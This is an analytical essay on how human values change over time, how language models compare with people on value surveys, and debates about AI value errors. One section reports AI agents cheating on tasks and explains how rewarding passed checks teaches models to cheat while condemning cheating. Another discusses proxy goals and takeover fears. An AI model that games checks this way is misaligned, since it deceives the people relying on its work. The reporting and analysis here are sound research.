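People often overestimate how far values have moved. In a 2022 study, Adam Mastroianni and Jason Dana asked 943 Americans to guess how people had answered 51 national poll questions at the earliest and latest dates. Mastroianni describes the results in Experimental History's *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*. On average, participants overestimated the change on 57% of the questions, underestimated it on 20%, and got the direction wrong on another 20%. For instance, they thought support for banning handguns had risen since 1987, but it had fallen.

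Older people judged the changes no more accurately than younger ones, even for decades they had lived through. Participants seemed to rely on a stereotype that the past was very conservative and the present is much more liberal. The stereotype is broadly true, but it led them to exaggerate most of the changes.

In *The accuracy of gist*, Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025) reply that this standard is too strict. They reanalysed the data along with two other studies, 2,236 people in total, and found a correlation of about 0.7 between the average perceived change and the actual change. Among participants who thought an opinion had changed, 70% picked the right direction. The two findings are compatible because guesses of exactly double the true change on every question would correlate perfectly with the true changes, yet be wrong every time.

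So people remember fairly well which attitudes moved, but not how far. Participants also underestimated some of the fastest changes, including those in attitudes to same-sex and interracial marriage. Someone who relies on memory will probably overestimate how far values in general have moved and miss how exceptional a few of the changes were.

People make a different mistake about everyday decency, which they tend to think is declining. In *The Illusion of Moral Decline* (2023), Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert collected 177 American survey questions, asked between 1949 and 2019, about whether morality was getting better or worse. On 84% of them, most people said it was getting worse. But when surveys asked about the present, such as whether people had been treated with respect the day before, the answers hardly changed between 1965 and 2020. The researchers suggest that people hear mostly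 bad news about strangers, and that bad memories lose their emotional force faster than good ones. Consistent with this, their participants saw no such decline among people they knew personally, or in the years before they were born.

Survey answers could also stay the same while behaviour changed, if people's standards changed with it. A woman who told a pollster in 1965 that everyone had treated her with respect might have put up with remarks that her granddaughter would call insulting. Laboratory games avoid this problem because researchers count how often players choose to share money rather than keep it. Yuan and colleagues (2022) combined 511 such studies from the United States and found that cooperation between strangers rose slightly between 1956 and 2017.

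## How often do generational trends reverse?

Values that have changed can change back. In the American South, published defences of slavery hardened while opinion elsewhere turned against it, and homicide in western Europe rose after 1960 following a long decline. The decades-long decline of religion in America has levelled off but so far not reversed. To count reversals, we have to distinguish them from pauses, random variation in polls, and changes in only one part of a population.

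### A test for a reversal

A trend has reversed if several polls show a population's average moving one way for years and then moving back by more than sampling error can explain. In a plateau, the average stops moving. In a split, groups move apart, and the average may rise, fall or stay still depending on their sizes.

American support for same-sex marriage makes a good test case. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) puts it at 71% in 2022 and 2023, 69% in 2024 and 65% in May 2026. The latest poll interviewed 1,001 adults and has a margin of error of 4 points either way, according to Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux's *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (2026). The earlier polls have margins too, and the two combine as

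margin for the change = √(first margin² + second margin²)

If the earlier polls were the same size, the margin of error for a change between any two polls is √(16 + 16), or 5.7 points. A fall of 6 points barely exceeds that, and because Gallup rounds its percentages, the unrounded fall could be from 5 to 7 points. Averaging the 2022 and 2023 polls reduces the margin of error for the change to 4.9 points. But those two years have the highest readings in the series, and the highest readings tend to be slightly too high by chance.

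The decline is probably real, partly because support fell in every poll after 2023. If true opinion had stayed constant, four polls in a row would come out in falling order only once in 24 times. The share who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable also fell, from 71% in 2022 to 62% in 2026.

American support for same-sex marriage rose 44 points between 1996 and 2022, and the recent fall of about 6 points has undone roughly a seventh of that. The fall has been slightly faster than the rise, at 2 points a year since 2023 compared with 1.7. Some adults must have changed their minds, because generational replacement is too slow to explain the whole fall. Only about 3.5% of American adults die in three years, and slightly more people turn 18, so support would have dropped by less than 5 points even if everyone who died had favoured same-sex marriage and everyone who came of age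 opposed it.

Most of them were Republicans.

| | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same-sex marriage should be legal, 2022 and 2026 | 55%, 37% | 73%, 67% | 87%, 87% |
| Gay or lesbian relations are acceptable, 2022 and 2026 | 56%, 35% | 72%, 64% | little change, now 81% |
| Changing one's gender is acceptable, 2021 and 2026 | 22%, 5% | 48%, 42% | 67%, 60% |

If three in ten adults are Republicans, an 18-point fall among them lowers national support for same-sex marriage by 5.4 points, nearly the whole decline. The 6-point fall among independents is within the margin of error for a group that size. Some Republicans who support same-sex marriage may have left the party, which would lower support among Republicans without anyone changing their mind, but it wouldn't lower national support. So the national trend has reversed, and the cause is a split between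 the parties.

Overall acceptance of changing one's gender fell from 46% in 2021 to 38% in 2026, which is more than sampling error would explain. Gallup first asked about it in 2021, so the figures are evidence of a decline, but they can't establish whether it reversed an earlier rise.

### Forty countries on the cultural map

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, looked for reversals in 40 countries, mainly to check whether AI models represent them correctly. They used WVS data from about 1999 to 2023 and placed each country on the two axes of Inglehart's cultural map at each of its three or four surveys. The positions form a path, and they measured

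straightness = distance from first position to last ÷ total length of the path

A country that always moves in the same direction scores 1. One that moves 0.3 units and then 0.2 units back scores 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2.

They first set aside four countries that had moved less than 0.13 units per decade: Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus. (The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map.) For the rest, they redrew the respondents at random 2,000 times to see how much sampling error could change the path. They called a path directional if the whole range of straightness from these redraws was above 0.7, and a candidate reversal if it was all below 0.5. Ten countries were directional, including Germany, Canada and Turkey, seven were candidate reversals, and the other 19 were ambiguous.

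Daryani and colleagues then put the seven candidates through two checks. The first was whether each path turned sharply back on itself, and all seven did, by at least 129° (180° is straight back). Countries with only three surveys could not have failed this check, because a path with a single turn has to bend by more than 120° to score below 0.5. The second check was more demanding and redrew each path with Welzel's indices of secular and emancipative values. Vietnam's path then came out almost straight, at 0.97, so they moved it to the ambiguous group, which left six reversals.

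| Country | Sharpest turn | Where it turned | Straightness on Welzel's indices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesia | 165° | Traditional to secular-rational axis | 0.13 |
| India | 169° | Both axes | 0.21 |
| Zimbabwe | 146° | Mainly survival to self-expression | 0.23 |
| Jordan | 169° | Mainly survival to self-expression | 0.35 |
| Japan | 129° | Survival to self-expression | 0.40 |
| South Korea | 129° | Survival to self-expression | 0.70 |

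Including South Korea is generous, since 0.70 would not count as a reversal under the original rule. Japan and South Korea also reversed only on the axis that includes happiness and trust in other people, so mood may have changed there while views of what is right did not. Indonesia and Zimbabwe had only three surveys each, so one unrepresentative sample in the middle could make the trend appear to reverse. Redrawing respondents from the same sample would not reveal this problem.

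Six of the 40 countries (15%) reversed, but the true share could be much higher because half the countries are ambiguous. Among the 16 that followed a clear path, more than a third reversed. The measure counts reversals in either direction, so these countries may have turned back toward either traditional or secular values.

### After the Soviet collapse

These surveys start too late to include the best-known reversal. Several former Soviet states moved towards survival and traditional values after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s, according to work by Inglehart and Baker that Daryani and colleagues cite. Russia's output fell by about two-fifths between 1990 and 1998, and men's life expectancy dropped by some six years in the first half of the decade. If people move towards self-expression values when they feel secure, we would expect a collapse like this to move them back. But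 part of the shift was surely unhappiness, which counts towards the survival score.

The return of religion in Russia is easier to interpret. The Pew Research Center, using surveys by the International Social Survey Programme, found that the share of Russians who identified as Orthodox Christians rose from 31% in 1991 to 72% in 2008. This is a latent-scale shift of 1.1 SD in 17 years, faster than the rise in American support for same-sex marriage. Some of the increase came from people becoming more willing to admit belief, which had been risky to do under communism. The share attending services monthly rose much less, from 2% to 7%, so for many people the change may have reflected national identity more than religious belief.

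Russia did not move back afterwards. Its values changed so little between its 2006 and 2017 surveys that it is one of the four stable countries.

### Are young men turning against gender equality?

In 2024, King's College London found that young men were more likely than baby boomers to think feminism does more harm than good. Bobby Duffy, who directs its Policy Institute, called this a new and unusual pattern, because young people are normally more comfortable with emerging norms (Fortune, 2024). Two years later, a survey by the polling company Ipsos and King's seemed to confirm the pattern. Across 29 countries, 31% of Generation Z men agreed that a wife should always obey her husband, compared with 13% of baby boomer men (Ipsos, *Almost a third of Gen Z men globally agree a wife should obey her husband*, 2026).

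Women showed the same pattern at a lower level, with 18% of Generation Z women and 6% of baby boomer women agreeing. On the latent scale, the gap between the generations is about 0.6 SD for both sexes, so whatever produced it affected women as well as men.

The samples may have produced some of the gap between generations. Agreement ranged from 4% in Sweden to 66% in Indonesia, and every country counts equally in the average. In Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa, where agreement was high, the respondents were more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Older people who answer online surveys there are probably even less typical of their generation than young respondents are of theirs, which would exaggerate the gap.

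Young men may also agree with statements more readily. In Ipsos' *International Women's Day 2026* (2026), they were more likely than baby boomer men to call themselves feminists (36% and 27%) and to say that successful women are more attractive to men (41% and 27%). But this tendency can't explain all their answers. If a fifth of young men agreed with every statement and the rest answered as baby boomer men did, 30% would say wives should obey their husbands, which is close to the actual figure. But 63% would also say things would work better with more women in positions of responsibility, and only 53% did.

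The larger problem is that these figures come from a single date, so they can't show whether young men used to answer differently. Ipsos has tracked agreement that equal rights for women have gone far enough, and it rose in nearly every country between 2019 and 2026. In Poland it went from 28% to 46%. But that question asks people to judge how much has been done, so someone could come to agree because more had been done.

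Longer American series show little sign of a reversal. *No, young men are not turning away from gender equality* (Reeves and Downey, 2024) examines GSS questions about working mothers, family roles and women in politics, and finds that support for equality rose among young men and everyone else. Young men became somewhat less favourable to special efforts to hire women, while young women became more favourable. Reeves and Downey also describe a YouGov experiment in which 32% of Americans said yes when asked whether they were feminists, but 77% said men and women should have equal rights and status and be treated equally in every way.

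An earlier alarm about young men turned out to be premature. Fortune (2017) examined a *New York Times* claim that the share of men aged 18 to 25 who rejected the male-breadwinner family had fallen from 83% in the 1990s to 72% in 2014. Newer data suggested the opposite trend. If about 100 young men answered each time, the margin of error for the change would have been about 11.5 points, slightly more than the reported 11-point fall.

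Much of the political gap between the sexes opened because women's views changed. Deckman (2026) reports in *Ahead of the Midterms, Are Gen Z Women and Men Diverging Politically?* that American women under 30 have become far more liberal since 2000, while young men's views have stayed largely steady. Young men can feel aggrieved without opposing equality. *Why most young men aren’t persuaded by masculinity politics* (Undem and Gans, 2026) reports a survey of 1,661 Generation Z adults in which 60% of the men said society blames men for most of its problems, but only 25% thought women's gains had come at men's expense.

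Researchers at the University of Helsinki analysed European Social Survey data on more than 400,000 adults and found that the values of men and women had not moved apart in any country. Men aged 18 to 29 did not care more about power or achievement than before, according to *Jonge mannen steeds conservatiever?*, a report in the Belgian magazine MO*. But these are basic values, and a man could turn against feminism without changing them.

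There is also evidence on the other side. The University of Melbourne's *Young people more likely to hold hostile attitudes towards women, study finds* (2026) reports that 30% of boys aged 13 to 17 in an Australian study thought men had more right than women to scarce jobs. About a quarter agreed that feminism is damaging and that people should resist it, with violence if necessary. That question combined two claims, so a boy who accepted only the first may still have agreed. In over a third of the countries that Menkhoff and Wrohlich compared, the youngest adults were more traditional than slightly older ones, a pattern that one company's online samples can't easily explain.

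Young men may be becoming more traditional about gender in some countries, but the American and European trends don't support a general reversal. Showing one would require asking men of the same age the same question at different dates, and most of the alarming figures come from questions that weren't asked in earlier years. If young men do become more traditional, they may be conforming to views they wrongly believe most people hold. King's College London's *Gen Z men more likely than Baby Boomers to think society holds traditional views* (2026) found that young British men were more likely than other generations to misjudge what society thinks about gender.

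### Support for democracy among the young

Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk raised a similar alarm about democracy in *The Democratic Disconnect* (2016). The WVS asks people to rate from 1 to 10 how important it is to them to live in a democracy. About 72% of Americans born in the 1930s chose 10, compared with about 30% of those born in the 1980s.

The political scientist Erik Voeten objected that this treats a 9 the same as a 1. Suppose that 70% of the old choose 10 and the rest choose 9, while only 30% of the young choose 10 and the rest choose 9. The chart would show a 40-point drop, although the averages are 9.7 and 9.3. Amy Alexander and Welzel added that young people had also been less attached to democracy in earlier surveys, and had become more attached as they aged.

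Foa and Mounk partly answered that second objection by also comparing people of the same age in different years. In 1995, 16% of Americans in their late teens and early twenties called democracy a bad system for the country, and in 2011, 24% did. But with 200 young people in each survey, the margin of error for the change would be nearly 8 points, so this rise is about the largest that chance alone would be likely to produce.

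Later British data support the critics. *Do Gen Z really want a dictatorship?* (Duffy and Morini, 2025) reports that in 2009 only about 65% of millennials thought democracy was a good way to govern, compared with over 80% of older generations, but by 2022 nearly 90% of millennials did. Duffy and Morini were responding to a poll for the broadcaster Channel 4, in which 52% of people aged 13 to 27 wanted a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections. Similar questions in other British surveys of young people had produced very different results.

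| Survey | Ages | In favour of a strong leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Onward, 2022 (online panel) | 18–34 | 61% |
| Channel 4, 2024 (online panel) | 13–27 | 52% |
| WVS, 2022 (random sample) | 18–26 | 27% |
| FGS, 2024 (a choice between a strong leader and democracy) | 18–34 | 20% |
| British Election Study, 2024 (large academic online panel) | 18–28 | 13% |

Duffy and Morini suspected that people who rush through online surveys see "strong leader", agree, and barely read the rest. They tested this on about 2,000 people aged 13 to 27. With Channel 4's wording, 39% agreed, compared with 28% when the part about parliament and elections was in bold capitals and 22% when "dictator" replaced "strong leader". Only 6% wanted a dictator and also said the dictator should face no checks from MPs and be able to avoid elections altogether.

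The gap between 61% and 13% is larger than nearly any generational change in the polls, yet the questions were about the same idea, in the same country, within about two years. A researcher who used one of these surveys as the starting point and another as the end could report either a collapse or a triumph of democratic values.

### What makes a trend turn back?

Pippa Norris and Inglehart proposed the best-known explanation in *Cultural Backlash* (2019). They argued that the spread of self-expression values in rich democracies provoked a backlash among older and less educated people who had once held the majority view. These people came to feel like strangers in their own country and voted for leaders who promised to restore the old norms.

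On this account, voters could feel the loss more strongly without changing their own values, so it explains election results better than it explains a fall in a poll average. It also places the resistance mainly among the old, so it can't explain a turn among young men. One would also expect a backlash against same-sex marriage while the norm was changing fastest, but Republican support was still at 55% in 2022, seven years after the Supreme Court ruling.

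Insecurity is the best explanation for the post-Soviet turn, but it explains the change in the United States poorly. Although support for same-sex marriage there peaked just as inflation reached 9% in 2022, Democrats' views did not change even though they faced the same price increases.

The split between the parties suggests that people followed political leaders. Gallup notes that the fall came as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programmes, and in the past five years most Republican-controlled states have passed laws restricting transgender people's access to medical treatment, bathrooms or sports. But Republican support for same-sex marriage had risen for two decades while most of the party's leaders opposed it. Leaders may have more influence when they campaign on a subject than when they only hold an opinion about it. Voters can also influence politicians who are looking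 for a popular cause. A panel survey that interviewed the same Republicans before and after 2022 could help separate these possibilities, and would show how many supporters of same-sex marriage had left the party rather than changed their minds.

A decline within one party can lower overall support only so far. If three in ten adults are Republicans, and all of them came to oppose same-sex marriage while everyone else kept their present views, about 54% of Americans would still support it.

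## How far are AI systems from people on the same value surveys?

Researchers have also asked large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text, the survey questions behind these trends. The models' answers give a rough idea of whether they differ from people more than countries or generations differ from one another.

### How a model takes a survey

The researcher sends the model a survey question with its answer options and tells it to reply with one of them, but has to leave out many questions. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) used only 144 of the 259 questions in the latest WVS, partly because an LLM has no nationality and cannot say what happened to it in the last twelve months.

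People in a country disagree, so researchers need a spread of answers from a model to compare with theirs. Some ask the model the same question many times. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, use the probability the model gives each possible start of its reply. If "A" has a probability of 0.6, "B" has 0.2 and other words share the rest, the answers count as 75% A and 25% B. Liu, Kaneko and Chu told each model to estimate the percentages "based on your understanding of how humans may respond". This last method measures what a model has learned about people, and its estimates can be accurate even if its own answers would be very different from theirs.

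Each of these spreads measures how much one model's answers vary, not how much people in a population differ. A thousand answers from one model are like a thousand interviews with the same person, who may waver. The spread also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely word. Raising it makes the answers more varied without adding anyone's opinion.

### 106 models and 95,000 people

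Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, gave 242 WVS questions to 106 LLMs and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people interviewed between 2017 and 2022. They asked each question with 625 imaginary backgrounds, which varied economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and rank in a hierarchy, for a total of about 150,000 queries per model. They converted the answers into scores from 0 to 1 on Schwartz's ten basic values.

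Each country and each model then has ten averages and a spread around them, and the distance between any two combines both. For one value, it is

distance² = (difference between the averages)² + (difference between the SDs)²

Suppose a country averages 0.5 with an SD of 0.2, and a model averages 0.8 with an SD of 0.1. The squared distance is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, so the distance is about 0.32, and 90% of the squared distance comes from the difference in averages. The full version covers all ten values at once and accounts for which scores rise and fall together.

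The two most different countries were 0.484 apart, equivalent to a gap of about 0.15 on each of the ten values. Most of the LLMs were further than that from even their closest country. About 92% of the squared distance came from differences between the models' average answers and people's. The models' answers also varied little, and 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the people of any country. But making the models' answers more varied would hardly bring them closer to people's, because the averages would still be far apart.

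Differences between countries are usually larger than the change within one country over a few decades. So, taken at face value, the result means most LLMs are further from any living population than that population is from its parents' generation.

### Is the distance real?

National averages are a narrow standard, because most of the variation in values is between people in the same country. Zhang and colleagues put the average distance between people at 0.527, more than the distance between the two most different countries, although they calculated the distance between people more simply, without the term for spread. Many people might therefore fail the test that most LLMs fail. The researchers also sorted the respondents into five groups of people with similar values, which allows a fairer comparison.

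| | Distance from the world average |
| --- | --- |
| Average of the largest group (37% of people) | 0.17 |
| Average of the smallest group (about 10% of people) | 0.69 |
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was about as far out as many real people. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were well beyond even the smallest group.

Gemini's distance of 1.51 is equivalent to differing by nearly half the scale on every value. If the average person scores near the middle, a model could be that far away only by answering close to one end of the scale on almost every value. Schwartz's method usually subtracts each respondent's average rating, but Zhang and colleagues' formula does not, so some of the distance may come from how models use the scale rather than from their values.

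Training could produce such answers, because developers reward models for replies that people approve of. A model may therefore give the answer that sounds best. Zhang and colleagues think this training pushes models towards an idealised set of values. If so, the survey partly measures what a model has learned to present as good. The people in the comparison were under much less pressure to give admirable answers.

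Prompts also changed the scores. When models reasoned step by step before answering, their average score for hedonism rose by 0.056, more than a third of the 0.15 gap between the most different countries. A prompt written to increase one small model's score for power raised it from 0.44 to 0.85, although similar prompts barely changed its score for tradition. The main comparison also pools the models' answers from 625 imagined situations, many of them stressful, whereas the people answered as themselves.

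These problems make the exact distances unreliable. They probably don't explain the whole gap for the models furthest from people, but they could for those near the human range.

The distance between models and people rises and falls across successive releases. On a two-dimensional map of the ten values, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were 5.3, 4.8, 3.9, 6.7 and 4.8 units from the human centre, respectively. Reducing ten dimensions to two distorts distances, so the units mean little, but the models' positions vary more than those of human cohorts.

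### In which direction do the models differ?

Stimulation was the highest-scoring value for nine of the twelve closed-source models in Zhang and colleagues' main table. Nine were also closest to the smallest human group, whose members score high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Taken literally, these results mean that the typical commercial chatbot highly values excitement and status.

The labels are too doubtful to support that reading. Five LLMs voted on which values each WVS question measures, and Zhang and colleagues tested several of the same LLMs. All five labelled the question about the importance of friends as measuring stimulation and conformity, but it fits much better under benevolence, which Schwartz defines as concern for people close to oneself. With these labels, power ranks second among people worldwide, yet Schwartz and Bardi found that people ranked it last. The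 mislabelling distorts the distances between people and models less, because the same rules apply to both.

If the labels for stimulation and self-direction are roughly right, the models lean towards openness to change, as later-born Europeans do. They would then differ from the average person partly in the direction Europe was already moving. Comparisons of the models with age groups and earlier surveys test this more directly.

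*The Generation Gap* (Liu, Maturi and colleagues, 2024) compared six early LLMs, including GPT-3.5, with six age groups in 62 countries. In the United States and China, the models' answers were usually closest to those of younger people, but the pattern was weaker in Ethiopia and Nigeria. The researchers ranked the age groups by closeness, so a model could be closest to the young and still be far from everyone. If the oldest group scored 40 on some scale, the youngest 60 and the model 95, the model would count as leaning young, even though it would be 35 points from the youngest group and the two generations only 20 points apart. On some questions, the models were far from every age group. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences makes a model's views extreme, for example by turning a mild lean towards secular answers into firm atheism.

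Liu, Kaneko and Chu compared LLMs with the three latest waves of the WVS, using 75 questions common to all three. The models matched the most recent wave best. This is weak evidence about the models' own values, because the researchers asked the models how people would respond. They also chose the countries by how well each model matched them in the latest wave, which biased the comparison toward that wave.

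### Asking a model to answer for a country

Models' answers may be far from people's only because nobody tells the models whom to represent. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, using 101 WVS questions, four LLMs and 13 country-language pairs. They measured the gap between a model's answer and the country's answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

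| What GPT-5.4 was told | Gap |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the country | 0.343 |
| The user comes from the country | 0.336 |
| Answer as if you came from the country | 0.313 |
| Predict how someone from the country would answer | 0.270 |

The best prompt closed only about a fifth of the gap. Some of the remaining gap was unavoidable, however accurate the model was, because it gave one answer to each question. If 60% of people in a country say yes and 40% say no, the best single answer is still off by 0.4.

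The improvement was largest on religion. It was weak on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 overestimated trust among Indians and did not predict the unusually high trust in China. Predictions for Britain, Canada and the United States hardly improved, which suggests models predict broad contrasts between countries better than finer ones. Jian and colleagues found that LLMs also simulate people from wealthier countries more accurately.

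Asking in a country's own language gave mixed results. Wedgwood and colleagues found that changing only the language slightly widened the gap for three of their four models. Jian and colleagues found that using the local language generally made simulations more accurate, though the effect depended on the model. In Liu, Kaneko and Chu's study, it improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons, probably because they asked models to describe people's answers, and the language of a question, such as German, is a good clue to which people to describe.

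LLMs also have difficulty describing a country at a given date, because their descriptions tend to lag behind real change. *ChronoCulture* (2026) tests this with dated questions. For example, the most common French response to the statement that people worry too much about the environment changed from agreement in 2010 to disagreement in 2020.

### A model that has read nothing since 1930

Another way to study old values is to train a model only on old texts. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used Talkie, an LLM trained on English texts published before 1930, to complete twelve unfinished sentences based on questions from old polls. Talkie completed the sentence about striking or spanking a misbehaving child with "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". It completed the one about marriage between people of different races with "unsuccessful",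 because racial differences were "hostile to harmony in marriage".

Both answers fit the early American polls, in which nearly everyone could accept spanking and almost nobody approved of interracial marriage. But the researchers chose one answer to each question from many samples, so the results can't show what share of people held a view. They also warn that the model's answers do not establish what people in 1930 believed. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well LLMs represent the past, cautions that the written record is a biased sample and that a model of old texts may not be a model of their writers' minds.

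Talkie is better evidence about LLMs than about people's values in 1930. It suggests that a model's moral judgments depend heavily on the period its training texts come from, so a modern model's answers about race or spanking partly reflect the past century of change in human values.

### Answers and conduct

A survey records what a model writes when asked about values, but the model may act differently when it has a task to finish. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its "Frontier Hazard Tracker", a public record of its own safety tests. It includes how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs.

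Survey answers are unlikely to differ as much. Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that the LLMs they tested described opinion in fairly similar ways, perhaps because the models had learned from similar texts. A model can easily answer "never" when the WVS asks whether cheating on taxes is ever justifiable, and then cheat on its next task.

One reason a model's behaviour can differ from its survey answers is that a survey question names the moral issue, while a task usually doesn't. Another is that developers reward acceptable answers when training a model on conversation, but on tasks they often reward a result that passes an automatic check. A model can therefore learn to condemn cheating when asked about it and still cheat on tasks. People also fall short of their answers, as American employers did when they kept favouring white applicants while approval of racial equality rose.

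The cheating rates depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose, and the models might rank differently on another set. Zhang and colleagues did not measure cheating on tasks, and their main table covers older models than the ones named here, so its value scores can't be matched to Gray Swan's rates. To test whether a model's stated values predict its conduct, researchers would have to give the same models both the survey and the tasks, then check whether those that condemn cheating most strongly cheat least.

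## Is human value change large or small beside the AI value errors people fear?

Survey answers and cheating rates describe current AI systems. The larger fear is that a future system with the wrong values will have enough power to reshape the world. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that such a system's values would differ from ours more than ours differ from our ancestors', because he thinks human values have already changed enormously and will keep changing. Several people who have argued with him think human change is mild compared with what AI could bring.

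### Four kinds of error

An AI system might lack one human value altogether. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) gives the best-known examples. One is a mind that has nearly every human value but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky claims that more than one value would be fatal to leave out, but not that every value would be. His *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of his list.

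A system could also have all the right values but weigh them wrongly. It might care about both safety and freedom, as people do, but care so much about safety that it never lets anyone climb a mountain. Parents and children often disagree because they, too, weigh the same values differently.

An AI might instead pursue a stand-in for what people want. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that wants the feeling of having helped a friend, and so produces the feeling without helping anyone. An AI agent that passes an automatic check without doing the task makes the same kind of error on a small scale.

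Finally, a system's goals might have nothing to do with human ones. The standard example is a machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect current methods to produce goals about as alien. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares training an AI with evolution. Evolution favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sucralose, a sweetener that gives the body almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares think a powerful AI would invent its own equivalents of sucralose, and that its preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" (quoted in Hanson's review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025)).

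### Why distance doesn't measure the loss

How much an error costs depends on how goods combine. Suppose a society cares about friendship, discovery and comfort, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and has a budget of 1 to divide among them. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the amounts it spends on each, one way to score the result is a weighted product:

value = x₁^0.4 × x₂^0.3 × x₃^0.3

Here a complete lack of any one good makes the total zero. Another way is a weighted sum of square roots:

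value = 0.4√x₁ + 0.3√x₂ + 0.3√x₃

Each extra unit of a good still helps less than the one before, but plenty of one good can make up for the lack of another.

Now a successor takes over the budget and spends it optimally by its own weights. The table shows the outcome's score by the original society's weights, as a share of the best score that society could have achieved itself. The distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two sets of weights.

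| Successor's weights | Distance | Value kept (product) | Value kept (sum) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.14 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.37 | 73% | 82% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.37 | 0% | 85% |

A small change in the weights reduces value by about 3% under either formula. The other two successors are equally far from the original society, so a survey that reported only distance would give them the same result. Under the product, the successor that ignores comfort loses all the value, while the one that cares much less about friendship keeps nearly three-quarters. Under the sum, the one that ignores comfort does slightly better. So even if the measured distances between language models and people were exact, they wouldn't show how much of what people care about a powerful model would preserve.

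Real values probably combine in both ways, some like factors in a product and others like terms in a sum. Nobody can be happy without being conscious, so consciousness works like a factor. A world without music would be poorer, but people could still have friends and make discoveries, so music is more like a term. Most of Yudkowsky's examples are of the first kind, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *An even deeper atheism* (2024) that even some of these are open to dispute. Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of perfect experiences in a simulator. Either these friends' values would make the future worthless, or boredom and contact with reality matter less than Yudkowsky thinks.

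The AI researcher Katja Grace makes a different objection in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She argues that Yudkowsky's examples, which set a value to zero, imply little about small errors. A human face without a nose looks monstrous, but programs that learn to generate faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. The example of the three goods partly supports her. If the successor that ignored comfort spent 1% of the budget on it and split the rest equally, it would keep 46% of the value under the product instead of none.

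Many small errors can still add up. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, treats the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, and only one in a thousand scores about 0.48 or more. A future can therefore be moderately good in every respect and still lose most of its possible value. But the factors in this model vary at random over their whole range, whereas a successor that scored 0.9 on all five would keep 59% of the possible value.

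### Hanson's case that human values could drift as far

In his review, Hanson says that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about AI proves "way too much". He thinks it would count against our own descendants too. If nobody can predict what a mind will want after training or natural selection has changed it, then nobody can predict what people will want after a changing culture has shaped them.

Hanson set out the longer version in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), which rests on three premises. First, anthropologists have found that culture can make people want very different things. Second, cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at rates that roughly matched those of technological and economic change. Third, technological and economic change will probably become more than 50 times faster within about a century. He concludes that our descendants will soon have very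 different values even without AI. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, he said that people who live long enough see their culture change "even apparently in its deepest values".

At 50 times the present pace, ten years would bring as much change as 500 years, or 20 generations, do now. If an attitude shifted by 0.5 SD per generation, always in the same direction, it would move 10 SD, more than twice the 4.7 SD needed to go from 1% approval to 99%. If each generation's shift were equally likely to go either way, the typical distance would be 0.5 × √20, or about 2.2 SD, which is still roughly enough to go from 13% approval to 87%. The size of future drift therefore depends heavily on whether changes continue in the same direction, as opinion on slavery did, or reverse, as values in several countries have.

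Hanson's *World Value Drift* also uses the World Values Survey, and discusses the finding that Western countries moved towards personal choice over four decades while averages in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. He calls this mildly good news because he worries about the whole world drifting together. But he adds that elites everywhere are probably closer to the Western trend, and that other people tend to follow elites eventually.

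However, the same data count against him on the question of size. Several Asian economies grew faster in those decades than almost any economy had before. If values change at the pace of the economy, they should have moved further there than in Europe, but they did not. Poorer childhoods may have held change back, as they may have in Hong Kong, but that would mean human values are less pliable than his argument requires.

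A reader's comment under Hanson's review gives another answer. Most ways of putting iron together don't make an engine, but that doesn't mean any change to a car's design will stop the engine. Engineers can change the design safely because they know what they are doing, whereas random changes would ruin it. Hanson would say that human values have mostly changed without an engineer. Even so, each generation has had human parents and a human brain, and a culture that made nearly everyone miserable would probably have had trouble keeping its young.

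### Is human change mild?

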